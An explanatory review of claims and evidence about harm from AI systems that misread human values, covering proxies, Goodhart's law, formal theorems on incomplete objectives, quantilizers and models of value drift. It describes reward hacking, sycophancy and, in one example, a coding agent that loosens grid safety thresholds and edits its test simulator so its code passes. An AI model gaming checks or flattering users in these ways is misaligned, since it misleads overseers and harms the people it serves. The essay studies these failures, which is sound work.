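# Harms from AI systems that misread human values: the claims and the evidence

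## What is claimed, and what would count as evidence

Any computer system that ranks, recommends or decides on people's behalf relies on assumptions about what those people care about. Writers in AI safety, philosophy and social science claim that these assumptions are often too simple or too fixed, and that this harms people and societies. Suppose a company builds a video feed to maximise viewing time. A woman who uses it also wants eight hours of sleep, accurate news and good relations with her neighbours, but the feed's scoring includes none of these. If she is still up at two in the morning watching angry clips about people who vote the way her neighbours do, the company counts that as a success because it measures only how long she watches.

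This case may not show harm from misread values, although it appears to. She may like the clips even on reflection. The company may know that she would rather sleep but put advertising revenue first. The quarrel with the neighbours may have begun before the feed. Writers use some of the key terms differently, so these need to be defined before anyone can say whether such a case supports the claim.

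### Values that are many, and values that change

In these claims, human values are what people care about and would defend on reflection, rather than what they happen to choose or click. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) instead defines values as systematic preferences, the criteria by which people consistently pick one option over another. By that definition, a settled habit of watching videos until two in the morning would be evidence of a value.

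Complexity of value is the claim that human values are many, depend on context and trade off against each other, so that no short rule captures them. Heylighen gives the example of a shopper who weighs price, safety, looks, reliability, the effort of getting the product home and perhaps a wish to support the seller. Even with a fixed list of 24 criteria, nobody could put a number on elegance, or say whether sustainability counts three times as much as safety or one and a half times, or whether the scores can be added at all. People also rely on most of these criteria without noticing. Even people who share a value can disagree about what it supports. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) describes two people who both want what is good for their community but disagree about a polluting factory, which one of them defends because it brings jobs.

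The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a more demanding version of the claim in *Complexity of value*. He argues that an AI that had to be complete when its builders finished it, with no further chance to consult people, would need a large amount of information about what to aim for. He starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake, including truth, friendship, freedom, beauty, adventure and a good reputation. These do not seem to reduce to one another. A weak system that maximises happiness might give people more freedom because freedom makes them happier, but a powerful one would look for a more efficient way to produce happiness and drop the freedom. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can establish the thesis definitively without first settling what makes anything right or good. Strictly, the thesis is also about goals written by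 hand. It applies only partly to a system that learns from examples, though he adds that the examples may leave important distinctions unspecified.

Adaptability of value means that people and societies revise their values through experience, argument and changed conditions, as when a couple who never minded traffic have a child and start to care about a quiet street. Tzeng and Dignum infer that a system with a static objective may fail once its surroundings change, for instance when public concern for the environment grows. How often this happens depends on how fast values change, and they may change slowly. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), a study of simulated societies of language-model agents, found little drift in its personas' values and noted that long-term research on real people also finds values fairly stable.

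Stated preferences, what people say they want, can also conflict with revealed preferences, what their behaviour suggests they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, but later asks it to forget that and order her a burger. Her first instruction is a stated preference, and her later request looks like a revealed one. Neither clearly shows what Alice wants, because she may have changed her mind or may just be hungry.

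### Proxies and what happens when a system pursues them hard

A proxy is a measurable stand-in that a system pursues in place of the value it is meant to serve. Examination marks stand in for understanding, and viewing time for enjoyment. Some difference between the two is unavoidable and need not hurt anybody. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write *r\**(*x*, *y*) for how good an output *y* really is in reply to a prompt *x*, and *r̃*(*x*, *y*) for its proxy score. The proxy gap is then

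Δ(*x*, *y*) = *r\**(*x*, *y*) − *r̃*(*x*, *y*),

and the proxy is misspecified when it fails to preserve the order in which *r\** ranks outputs. A proxy with every number wrong and the order right would still pick out the best answer. Trouble starts where it ranks a worse answer above a better one.

Discussing chatbots requires two more terms. A reward model is a model trained on human judgements to score outputs, and developers use its scores to train another model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the procedure built around it, which Lambert (2025) describes in three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and train the reward model to predict them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score highly on these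 predicted preferences, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Wang and colleagues see a weakness in reducing many values, which vary with context and between people, to a single score.

Overoptimisation means optimising a proxy so far that the value it stands for begins to fall. Early in training, a high score tends to go with a good answer. Strong optimisation then drives the model towards kinds of answer that were rare in the reward model's training data, where a confident tone or length alone can be enough to earn a high score. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. An overoptimised model has improved at the task its developers set, but that task didn't quite match what they wanted.

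This general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, and is popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Heylighen gives the example of universities that judge scientists by their number of publications and get more papers with less in each. Taken literally, the adage is too strong. According to Lambert, RLHF made chatbots noticeably better to use even though it relies on a proxy throughout. A safe system does not need a perfect measure either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that safety does not require every rise in a task score to improve every human value. For any given system, the questions are how strongly it optimizes the proxy and what gets worse when it does.

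An induced preference shift is a change in what a person wants, caused by the system serving that person. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob does not want conspiracy videos until a recommender has shown him enough of them, and then he wants nothing else. Value lock-in occurs when one set of values or beliefs becomes dominant and hard to revise. On a small scale, an assistant that has learned that its user dislikes travel may stop mentioning trips, so she never finds out that she would now enjoy one.

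### Five failures that are easy to confuse

The woman with the feed can suffer from a misreading of her values in several ways, and they call for different remedies.

A system's score may leave out a value, as when it counts only minutes watched and ignores viewers' sleep. It may also include the right values but weight them wrongly. For example, a company might add a measure of news accuracy but give it so little weight that one more minute of viewing outweighs many false headlines. More measurement fixes the omission but not the weighting, which is partly a question of whose priorities should count.

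An assistant's picture of its user may also be out of date. For example, a user who followed wrestling for a year and lost interest in the spring may still have a feed full of it in the autumn. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, treat this picture as a running average of what the user has valued so far, which becomes outdated if it updates slowly. The obvious fix is to update it faster.

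Faster updating does not help, and may hurt, when the system changes the values it is meant to serve. Suppose months of angry clips have taught the woman to dislike her neighbours, and the feed now matches her taste exactly. Any test that compares the system's estimate of her wishes with her current wishes will show a good fit, and a system that updates quickly will adapt to her new dislike as readily as it would have adapted to her earlier affection. Tomašev and colleagues describe a related "trust trap", in which a person keeps relying on an assistant because the two agree, even though what they agree on no longer fits the conditions around them.

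A separate kind of failure occurs when a system represents a value correctly but does not act on it. A chatbot may explain, when asked, why people need sleep, and then keep suggesting one more episode. Heylighen thinks this is now the real difficulty. He argues that language models absorb human values from the text they learn from, and that the task is to make sure they apply them. If he is right, much of the older worry about machines that cannot grasp what people want does not apply to these systems. Something may still be missing from their training, however. A model can hold plenty of information about honesty even though the reward model used to train it scored flattery higher. A claim that a system "lacks" a value should therefore specify whether the value is missing from the model's knowledge or from the training signal.

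### The harms people claim

The claimed harms to individuals range from lost sleep and wasted hours to bad advice at a difficult time. They include sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm users' views or conduct more than the facts or fair judgement warrant. Lambert cites an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model, after which the chatbot applauded a user who reported feeling like both a god and a prophet.

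Other claims concern systems that treat groups unequally. A hospital programme that measures need by past spending will rate a patient who could never get an appointment as healthier than she is. A system that relies on a single score averaged from many people's judgements may poorly serve those whose judgements differ from the majority's. Tzeng and Dignum point to content moderation, where one group of users sees a sarcastic picture as a joke and another sees it as an insult.

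The claimed harms to social life are polarisation, dependence on machines for judgement and company, and growing sameness of opinion. Polarisation and sameness are opposite trends, but both could be real: feeds could divide people into opposing groups while assistants make opinions within each group more alike. Evidence of polarisation would therefore not support the claim of sameness, or vice versa.

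The largest claims are about the long-term future. Tomašev and colleagues fear that whole populations could get stuck with values that no longer suit their circumstances. Yudkowsky and others fear a very powerful system with a simple goal and no reason to spare anything the goal leaves out. Writers often illustrate this scenario with King Midas. Heylighen rejects it for language models, arguing that they have no drive of their own towards survival or dominance. The dispute depends on what future systems will be like, so records of past harm can settle only a little of it.

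### Four links, and the other explanations

A claim that somebody came to harm because a system misread human values is a causal claim, and it holds only if four links hold:

1. A value is missing from the system, or the system's picture of it is stale.
2. The system's behaviour follows from that gap.
3. Someone is worse off.
4. Closing the gap would have prevented the harm.

The first link includes cases where the system gives a person's values the wrong weight, since this is a gap in its picture of her values. Cases where the system has changed one of her values fit less easily. The gap there is between what she wants now and what she would have wanted without the system's influence.

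Accounts of harm most often skip the fourth link, where rival explanations can undermine the claim. The system may have had its facts wrong. A medical chatbot can give the patient's health proper weight and still get the dose wrong. The policy may have been unlawful, as when an agency uses software to collect debts that people do not owe, and better software would collect those debts faster. Or someone may have misused the system. If a swindler writes his letters with a chatbot, its understanding of his victims' values does not explain why he set out to rob them.

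Commercial incentive is the hardest rival explanation to separate, because it can be the reason a value is missing. One test is whether the feed's owner would have included an accurate measure of users' lost sleep in the score if it had one. If so, ignorance of the value did the harm. If not, a better picture of human values would have changed nothing, and the remedy lies with regulators or competitors. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), an analysis of press coverage, uses a list of risks that separates competition between developers and failures of governance from systems that act against human values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) relays a charge by Gebru and Torres that talk of "misaligned" AI helps those who build and deploy the systems to evade accountability.

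Sometimes a system copies human values accurately, and those values cause the harm. One respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, attributed harm to "human values imprinted into the model" rather than to any goals of the AI's own. A failure that seems to come only from training may also have other causes. In 2023 some chatbots refused to explain how to "kill" a computer process, apparently because they took the word as a threat. Lambert warns against blaming RLHF itself, since the developers' guidelines for the training data and their instructions to the finished product also shaped the result.

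### What each kind of evidence can show

Proofs establish what follows from their assumptions, and simulations show what such assumptions produce over time, but neither can show that a deployed system meets those assumptions. Tomašev and colleagues offer their model as a way to narrow down questions for richer tests. Studies of human values show how much a system could get wrong and how quickly an accurate account of those values would become outdated, but not whether any system has got them wrong. Tests of models bear on the first link, though a model that answers questions about values well may still act badly. Training experiments go further and give good evidence for the second link, because researchers can change the measure, hold everything else fixed and observe how the behaviour changes, usually without harming anyone.

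Showing that a system harmed people requires evidence from people. A randomised experiment on users can show that a system made them worse off on whatever the researchers measured, commonly over days or weeks, but it tests the fourth link only if one group gets a version with the gap closed. Records of deployed systems cover real stakes and large numbers, but many things change at once, so the cause is open to dispute. Official inquiries can obtain internal documents and take testimony, which makes them the best source on what a company or ministry knew and intended. However, they start from cases that went wrong, so they provide little evidence of how common such cases are. Null results have similar limits. If a month on a different feed leaves people's politics unchanged, that is evidence against a strong effect within a month, but hardly any evidence against an effect that takes ten years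 or works on everybody at once.

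## Thought experiments and proofs about values left out of an objective

The best-known argument about incomplete goals is the Greek myth of King Midas, who wishes that everything he touches would turn to gold and starves because his food turns to gold too. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the wish as an incomplete account of what Midas wanted, since it covered wealth but not food. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026), makes the general point that a system optimising a function of many variables will often push those left out of its objective to extreme values, so that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In Ovid's version of the myth, Midas survives because the god who granted the wish lets him wash it off in a river, and whether the wish can be undone also matters in the mathematics.

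### The missing value of boredom

In his 2009 essay *Value is fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that if a designer gets nearly everything right but leaves out one thing, the future is still ruined. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) credits him with this use of "fragile". The paper calls human value fragile if someone can take an accurate description of it, alter the description, optimise the world for the altered version, and end up with a world that has no value according to the original description.

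Yudkowsky's example is boredom. Suppose a very powerful system values everything that people value except novelty. It finds the best possible experience and fills the universe with repetitions of it, because nothing in its goal makes the second copy worth less than the first. Adding the missing value back is hard. According to a summary relayed by MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] In Praise of Boredom*, people do not want to get bored with breathing, do want to get bored with the same level of the same video game, and do not want a new shade of pixel to count as a new game. If a designer added only a simple reward for variety, the system might fill the universe with games that differ slightly in colour.

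Some readers object that boredom would appear by itself. They argue that a system that has to do science or build ships will fail if it repeats one action forever, so any capable system needs a drive to explore. Yudkowsky answers that exploring to find the best option is different from valuing variety for its own sake. A system that explored only to find the best option would stop once exploring no longer helped. That seems right, but the example still assumes a system that finishes its search, faces no diminishing returns and never receives a correction. It shows that an almost complete list of values can fail badly, but not how many such lists would.

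### Would an intelligent system read its goal so stupidly?

Another objection is to the whole style of argument. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) lists among the dissenters the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who gave a talk in 2024 called *Debunking the "dumb superintelligence" myth*. The objection implied by that title is that a machine able to turn the planet into gold against human resistance would have to understand people extremely well, and would therefore know that Midas did not want golden bread. The story requires a system that is brilliant at achieving goals but fails to understand what people want, and it is hard to see why anyone should expect that combination.

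Defenders of the argument answer that a system can cause harm without misunderstanding anything. A salesman on commission may sell a customer a car he knows she cannot afford. Likewise, if a system chooses actions by their score, understanding people better helps it predict what will raise the score but does not change what the score measures. In Marklund and colleagues' model, the system knows its surroundings fully and is dangerous because it is competent.

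This answer holds for a system whose objective was fixed in advance. It is weaker for a system whose task is to do what its users mean, because understanding people accurately is part of that task. Determining which description fits current language models, and how much they understand about values, requires tests rather than thought experiments. The Midas argument therefore survives Mitchell's objection, but only for systems that have the relevant knowledge and are not trying to use it on people's behalf.

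### A budget and a partial list

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell turned the story into a model they could prove results about. They describe the state of the world by *L* numbers, one for each attribute that people care about. A utility function *U* gives the overall value of a state and rises whenever any attribute rises. Resources are limited, so a cost function *C*, which also rises with every attribute, must stay at or below zero. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest value it can take.

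The "human" in the model stands for any designer and the "robot" for any AI system. The human can change the world only through the robot and cannot list everything that matters, so the human gives the robot a proxy that depends on only *J* of the *L* attributes. The robot then changes the world bit by bit, within the resource limit, until the proxy is as high as it can go. The model assumes almost nothing about the sequence of changes.

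Theorem 1 shows that if the process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor in that state. To prove this, suppose the robot has finished and some omitted attribute, say the variety of content in a feed, is still above its floor. The robot could lower variety a little and spend the freed resources on something the proxy counts. That would raise the proxy, so the robot had not finished. The argument assumes only that every attribute draws on a common budget, so it holds even without malice or misunderstanding.

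Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that having every omitted attribute at its floor need not be a disaster. Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which it is. It requires that, for every level of utility *u*, the set of states that the cost function permits and that are worth at least *u* be compact. This means that anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction must eventually run out of resources or fall below *u*. If this condition holds, then for any incomplete proxy and any level of utility, however low, there is some floor so low that fully optimising the proxy ends below that level. The converse also holds, so without compactness there is no such general guarantee.

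Compactness is likely when each additional unit of an attribute is worth less than the last. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as (∂*U*/∂*s*ᵢ) ÷ (∂*C*/∂*s*ᵢ), roughly the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. If every attribute's sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, then under some technical conditions on *U* and *C* the set is compact. Neth gives an example where the set is not compact. The budget is *x* + *y* ≤ 5, true utility is *x* + 2*y*, and the proxy counts only *y*. A unit of *y* uses as much of the budget as a unit of *x* and is always worth twice as much, so putting everything into *y* is best by both measures, and leaving *x* out of the proxy does no harm even though people value it.

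### The four-attribute feed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content feed. Its designer cares about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). True utility is A + B + C + D, but the designer uses A + B as the proxy because revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The squares of the four numbers can sum to at most 100, which represents limited attention and screen space.

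Let each floor be 0, and let the feed start at (2, 2, 6, 6), with high diversity and well-being but little revenue, as a chronological feed might. Suppose the system then raises A and B together while C and D fall together.

| State (A, B, C, D) | Proxy, A + B | Utility, A + B + C + D |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 6, 6) | 4 | 16 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

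At first, raising the proxy also raises utility, from 16 to 20, the most the budget allows. The proxy does not mark that point, so the system continues, giving up more and more of C and D for smaller and smaller gains in A and B. At (7, 7, 1, 1), the proxy has reached 99 per cent of its maximum and utility is back to 16. The last 1 per cent lowers utility to 14.1, so in this example only that final step leaves people worse off than at the start. If the company had stopped at 90 per cent of the maximum proxy score, utility would have been about 18.9. A different budget would move the turning point.

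The loss is bounded here because the floor is 0. Lowering the floor would not increase the loss, since a negative number also has a positive square and would use up budget for no gain. (For the same reason, the sum of squares meets the model's requirement that cost rise with every attribute only for values of 0 or more.) The unbounded loss of Theorem 2 requires a different cost function, such as the one in Neth's main example. There the budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, the true utility is *x* + *y* and the proxy is *x*. With a floor of 0 for both attributes, the robot ends at about (4.25, 0), where utility is about 4.25. If the floor of *y* drops to −10, the robot lowers *y* to −10 to raise *x* by a further 0.07, and utility falls to about −5.7. Utility keeps falling without limit as the floor of *y* is lowered further.

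### Changing the proxy along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two solutions. One is to make the robot hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is also a gain in utility. But the designer would have to stop the robot from affecting many things the designer has not managed to list, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard.

The other way is for the human to look at the world at regular intervals and either give the robot a new proxy or switch it off. This alone doesn't help in the worst case, because the robot might wreck an omitted attribute for a negligible gain before the first inspection. The only order certain to be safe is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it wastes nothing and lowers an omitted attribute only when this lets it increase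 something in the proxy. They prove that if the proxy consists of the attributes with the highest sensitivity at the moment, any small improvement in the proxy also improves utility. The human can repeat this with a new proxy each time, until the most sensitive attributes become equally sensitive.

In the feed, an attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its value, so the scarcest attributes matter most. At (2, 2, 6, 6) the sensitivities of revenue and engagement are 0.25, against about 0.08 for diversity and well-being, so A + B is the right proxy. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are equal and the human should stop the robot. Beyond that point A + B becomes harmful, though nobody's values have changed. If the human came back late and found the feed at (7, 7, 1, 1), they should switch the proxy to C + D, and utility would rise again.

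The result holds only if the robot changes the world no faster than people can respond and does not interfere with their attempts to change the proxy. The human must also be able to put any attribute into the proxy when its turn comes. The feed's designer left out community well-being because nobody could measure it well, and updating the proxy on a different schedule would not fix that. Where a good measure exists, the theorem gives unusually direct support to the claim that closing the gap would prevent the harm. If the robot also holds everything outside the current proxy constant, and each new proxy contains the most and the least sensitive attributes, the process converges on the best state the budget allows.

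### Neth's objections

Neth accepts Theorem 1 but doubts that compactness explains why proxies fail, partly because he considers the condition too weak. In his main example, the floors are 0 and compactness holds. Full optimisation of *x* lowers utility from 6 to 4.25 if the starting point is (3, 3), but raises it from 4 to 4.25 if the starting point is (2, 2). The floor prevents a loss in the second case, and Theorem 2 covers only cases where the floor is too low to do so. How low the floors are in hospitals, feeds or chatbots is an empirical question that the theorem doesn't settle.

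Neth also finds compactness too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a limit to how bad things can get. He takes the same example and passes true utility through a sigmoid, a curve that squeezes all numbers between 0 and 1. Compactness no longer holds, but the order of the states is unchanged, so the robot still heads for the same corner and misses the best state. This is persuasive, because a condition cannot be the cause of a failure that happens without it. Neth argues that two other conditions work better. One of them, which he calls Balance, starts from what the best feasible states look like.

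Neth also notes that Theorem 1 describes where optimisation ends up if it converges, but not how long that takes. A university department that maximises its publication count, an example Heylighen also uses, may publish more good work for years before the quality falls, by which time its members may have retired.

Neth also points out that the model covers only what he calls subset proxies, which leave some attributes out. A proxy might instead include every attribute but simplify the weights, as when someone who does not know how much happiness and beauty matter simply adds them up. Or it might track something that nobody values but that tends to accompany what they do value. Theorem 1 can be extended to this second kind, because its proof requires only that the proxy increase with the features it counts. Neth considers the restriction a limitation of the model but thinks subset proxies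 are worth studying anyway, because people often measure what is easy and leave out the rest. Cross and colleagues give the criticism more weight than he does.

### Proxies that are almost right

Cross and colleagues study proxies that leave nothing out. In their set-up, researchers train an agent until its value function *g* passes a test of closeness to the human value function *f*, and then deploy it. The more optimising power the agent has, the more likely the world is to end up in states that *g* rates highly. They call *g* "η-catastrophic" for *f* if, from every starting distribution and under every method of optimisation, the expected human value of the world ends at or below some level η as power grows without limit. If η is the value of the worst possible state, they call *g* simply "catastrophic". A value function that causes ruin under only some methods does not meet this definition.

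Their first case is a world with finitely many states, each worth something between 0 and 1. A function *g* passes the test if it differs from *f* on at most a fraction β of the states. If people rate at least two states differently and give none a 1, a catastrophic *g* can pass exactly when β is at least 1 divided by the number of states, meaning that the test tolerates at least one mistake. One such *g* matches *f* everywhere except at the worst state, where its value is 1.

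People can tolerate somewhat more error if they would regard some states as perfect. Provided that *f* takes at least three different values, a catastrophic *g* then has to be wrong about every perfect state as well as a bad one. With *m* perfect states, it can pass only if β is at least (*m* + 1) divided by the number of states, so the tolerable error rises with *m*.

The paper's example is a railway junction where an agent controls two switches, one for each of two trains. People rate the outcome at 0.9 if both trains go straight on, 0.7 if only the second turns and 0.4 if only the first turns, since turning causes delay. If both turn, they crash, and people rate that at 0. An agent that agrees with people about the first three outcomes but rates the crash at 1.0 is right about three outcomes in four, yet it will crash the trains because it rates that outcome highest. With ten switches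 there would be 1,024 possible settings, so an agent with one wrong value would disagree with people about less than 0.1 per cent of them.

Cross and colleagues prove that in a continuous world, some catastrophic *g* passes any test of this type, however small the tolerance. The proof adds a spike to *f* at its worst point, thin enough for a random sample to miss it almost every time. They admit that such a function is not particularly natural, and they expect the most natural proxies under a strong test to be well aligned. The construction still shows that a good average score is weak reassurance, because researchers sample states at random while a powerful optimiser goes to the highest point of *g*.

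Their last result needs no spike and seems more relevant to ordinary systems. A "tradeoff proxy" counts every attribute that people care about as good, but may weigh the attributes differently than people do. In some feasible states, nobody can improve one attribute without worsening another. For bounded worlds, Cross and colleagues prove that an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists exactly when people value at least one of these states at η or less. They give the example of an agent that buys ingredients for a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. One possible weighting leads it to serve as many meals as it can and sacrifice satisfaction completely. A tradeoff proxy still offers some protection, because the agent never misses a chance to improve one attribute without worsening another, and total catastrophe requires a rather odd set of feasible states.

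Suppose the proxy in the feed example now includes all four attributes but counts revenue and engagement twice as heavily as the others. Full optimisation takes the feed to about (6.3, 6.3, 3.2, 3.2), where utility is 19.0 out of a possible 20. If the proxy counts those two ten times as heavily, utility ends at 15.5, below the starting value of 16. In this example, a moderate error in the weights does little damage even under unlimited optimisation, but a very large one does about as much as leaving two values out.

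Cross and colleagues acknowledge that these theorems all concern whether a bad proxy exists, not how likely training is to produce one. Estimating that likelihood would require a probability distribution over the value functions that training might produce. Cross and colleagues suggest one that favours simple functions, because machine learning seems to favour them, but note that the estimate would depend on how simplicity is measured. The theorems also leave out the ways proxies can be useful. *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* (Zhu, De Souza and colleagues, 2025) examines when proxies reduce the number of examples a model needs to learn what people prefer. The rise and fall in the feed example is a better guide to practice than the spikes, since researchers have measured similar curves when optimising against reward models.

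### How much a designer would have to specify

Marklund and colleagues try to replace an existence result with a measure of how much information a safe objective must contain. They study consequentialist objectives, which judge a system only by outcomes. These objectives are attractive because a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. The alternative is to judge the system's actions directly, as developers do when they train it to imitate people.

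Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two systems that don't know what people want. The first follows a policy chosen with no knowledge of the world either, like a humanoid robot with an untrained network, which falls over and lies there. The best performance such a policy can achieve is *V*₀, which is useless but harmless. The second has full knowledge of the world and maximises an arbitrary score unrelated to human wishes, so it might rearrange everything. They take its average performance to be close to 0 and well below *V*₀, and they call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold *V*† between the two.

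Their first theorem assumes that the agent knows its environment and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about the environment. What is possible in the world gives no information about what people want, and the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Under these conditions, a proxy *r̂* that keeps the agent at or above the threshold must carry at least this many bits of information about the true reward *r\**:

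I(*r\**; *r̂*) ≥ (1/*p*) × D(*V*† ‖ ε).

Here *p* is the highest chance, averaged over environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome it aimed for. The small number ε is the average result of the system with the arbitrary score plus half its standard deviation. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(*a* ‖ *b*) = *a* log₂(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) log₂((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)), and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/*p* arises because any one safe outcome may be out of reach, so the designer has to supply a long list of alternatives.

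Marklund and colleagues apply this to a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. Its proxy is based on the number of power cuts and whether the code passes simulated tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds and then edits the simulator so that its code still passes. Designers could forbid both tricks once they had seen them, but the paper argues that there are too many possible tricks to list in advance. Its authors guess that one outcome might take terabytes to specify and that a designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes.

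Those figures come from the paper's assumptions about the world, not from the theorem. With *V*† at 0.5, ε at 0.001 and *p* at one in a million, the formula gives a minimum of about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. The real requirement could be higher, but the formula gives terabytes for each outcome only if safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare. They may be that rare if an outcome is the complete history of a power grid and nearly every possible history is noise, but nobody has measured this.

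The assumption that the values of different outcomes are independent matters just as much. A person who dislikes one blackout will dislike the next, and a learning system can use that. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second theorem in which outcomes come in groups, and the system generalises perfectly within each group but not at all between groups. They argue that this helps little, because a whole group may be as hard to reach as a single outcome. In their example, however, either every outcome in a group is attainable or none is. A broad group such as "the lights stay on" would ordinarily be much easier to reach than any single outcome within it.

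The paper's abstract claims that the results cover any objective from a modern industrial development pipeline. Its conclusion is more careful, because developers often stop training early and then deploy a system with frozen parameters, which does not explicitly maximise anything in use. The paper leaves to future work whether such a system behaves as though it were maximising something. It also predicts that continually updating the objective will help, which agrees with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result.

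### Limiting how hard a system optimises

If the harm comes from optimising an imperfect proxy to the limit, one remedy is to optimise it less. Marklund and colleagues prove a modest version of this, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They add a penalty for straying from the harmless uninformed policies, similar to the penalty in RLHF for moving too far from the original model. The agent can then do better than *V*₀ with some proxy and some strength of penalty, however few bits the designer may communicate, provided that some of those harmless policies are at least sometimes better than others. This too is an existence result, and it provides no method for finding the right amount of optimisation.

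Cross and colleagues favour designs such as quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A maximiser takes the action with the highest proxy score. A *q*-quantilizer ranks the available actions by the same score and draws one at random from the top fraction *q*, so with *q* at 0.1 it picks from the top-scoring tenth. No action is then more than ten times as likely as in a random draw from the whole pool, so an action that was very rare in the pool stays fairly rare however high its proxy score. If an agent with ten switches rates one crash setting as perfect and judges the other 1,023 settings correctly, a maximiser crashes the trains every time, while a quantilizer with *q* at 0.1 does so about once in 102 decisions. Over a hundred decisions, the quantilizer's chance of at least one crash still exceeds 60 per cent.

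With only two switches and *q* set to one half, the quantilizer chooses at random between the crash and the state where both trains go straight on, so it crashes them half the time. The average human value is 0.45, which is worse than the 0.5 from setting the switches at random. A quantilizer is only as safe as the pool of actions it draws from, and a pool that gives equal weight to everything physically possible is a poor one. A pool of settings that a competent signaller might choose would rarely include the crash, but it would also rarely include a brilliant timetable that no signaller had thought of. The hope of finding such solutions is one of the main reasons for building a powerful optimiser.

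## Models of values that change while a system holds them fixed

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proofs, people's values stay the same while a robot changes the world around them. Other researchers have modeled values that change too, sometimes because of the system itself. They worry that a system might hold people to values they would otherwise have outgrown, or lead them to values they would otherwise never have had.

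### A person, an assistant and a moving target

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind treat a person's values as a point in a space of many dimensions (60 by default in their simulations). Their model tracks three such points. V is what a user values now, M is her assistant's picture of those values, and E is the set of values that would serve her best in current conditions. E moves as conditions change, for instance when the population ages or a new technology spreads.

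At every step the assistant mixes a fraction λ of the user's current values into its picture:

M(*t* + 1) = (1 − λ) M(*t*) + λ V(*t*).

With λ at 0.1, the old picture makes up nine tenths of the new one. The user's own values change for four reasons. She explores a little at random, moves towards the average values of the people she knows, moves a fraction *w* of the way to E as she learns from experience, and moves a fraction α of the way to M. The last change represents the effect of regularly using an assistant that treats her as the person in its records.

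To find out how far behind she ends up, take one user, ignore the random exploration, and let E move in a straight line at a constant velocity *v*. Then

rate of change of V = α(M − V) + *w*(E − V),

rate of change of M = λ(V − M).

After a while all three points move at the same velocity *v*, with fixed distances between them. The second equation then gives V − M = *v*/λ, which is how far the assistant trails the user. Putting this into the first equation gives *v* = −α*v*/λ + *w*(E − V), and rearranging gives the distance by which the user trails the world:

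E − V = [(α + λ) / (λ*w*)] × *v*.

The fraction in brackets is her lag, measured in steps of drift. At the default learning rate of *w* = 0.05 it takes these values:

| Influence of the assistant, α | Speed of the assistant's updating, λ | User's lag, in steps of drift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 24 |

The same fraction equals (1/*w*) × (1 + α/λ). The first factor is the lag she would have without the assistant. The second is the assistant's contribution, which depends only on the ratio of its influence, α, to its updating speed, λ. An assistant that updates five times as fast therefore removes most of the extra lag, as the last row shows. If the world doesn't change, *v* is zero and there is no lag, however strong the influence.

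A long lag can cause only a small loss of utility. Tomašev and colleagues set utility at exp(−β*d*²), where *d* is the distance from E and β is 2 by default, so a perfect fit gives a utility of 1. The user does some tasks herself and delegates the others to the assistant, which acts on its own, older picture. With the default drift of 0.002 per step and λ = 0.1, her overall utility is about 0.99 with no influence, 0.98 at α = 0.1 and 0.87 at α = 0.5.

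### Sudden shocks and the trust trap

Tomašev and colleagues also simulated an abrupt change in conditions. They moved E by 0.8 units at once for 1,000 pairs of users and assistants, then counted the steps until average utility was back to 90 per cent of its earlier level. Recovery took longer the higher α was, and much longer when a strong pull (α above 0.25) was combined with an outdated picture (λ below 0.1).

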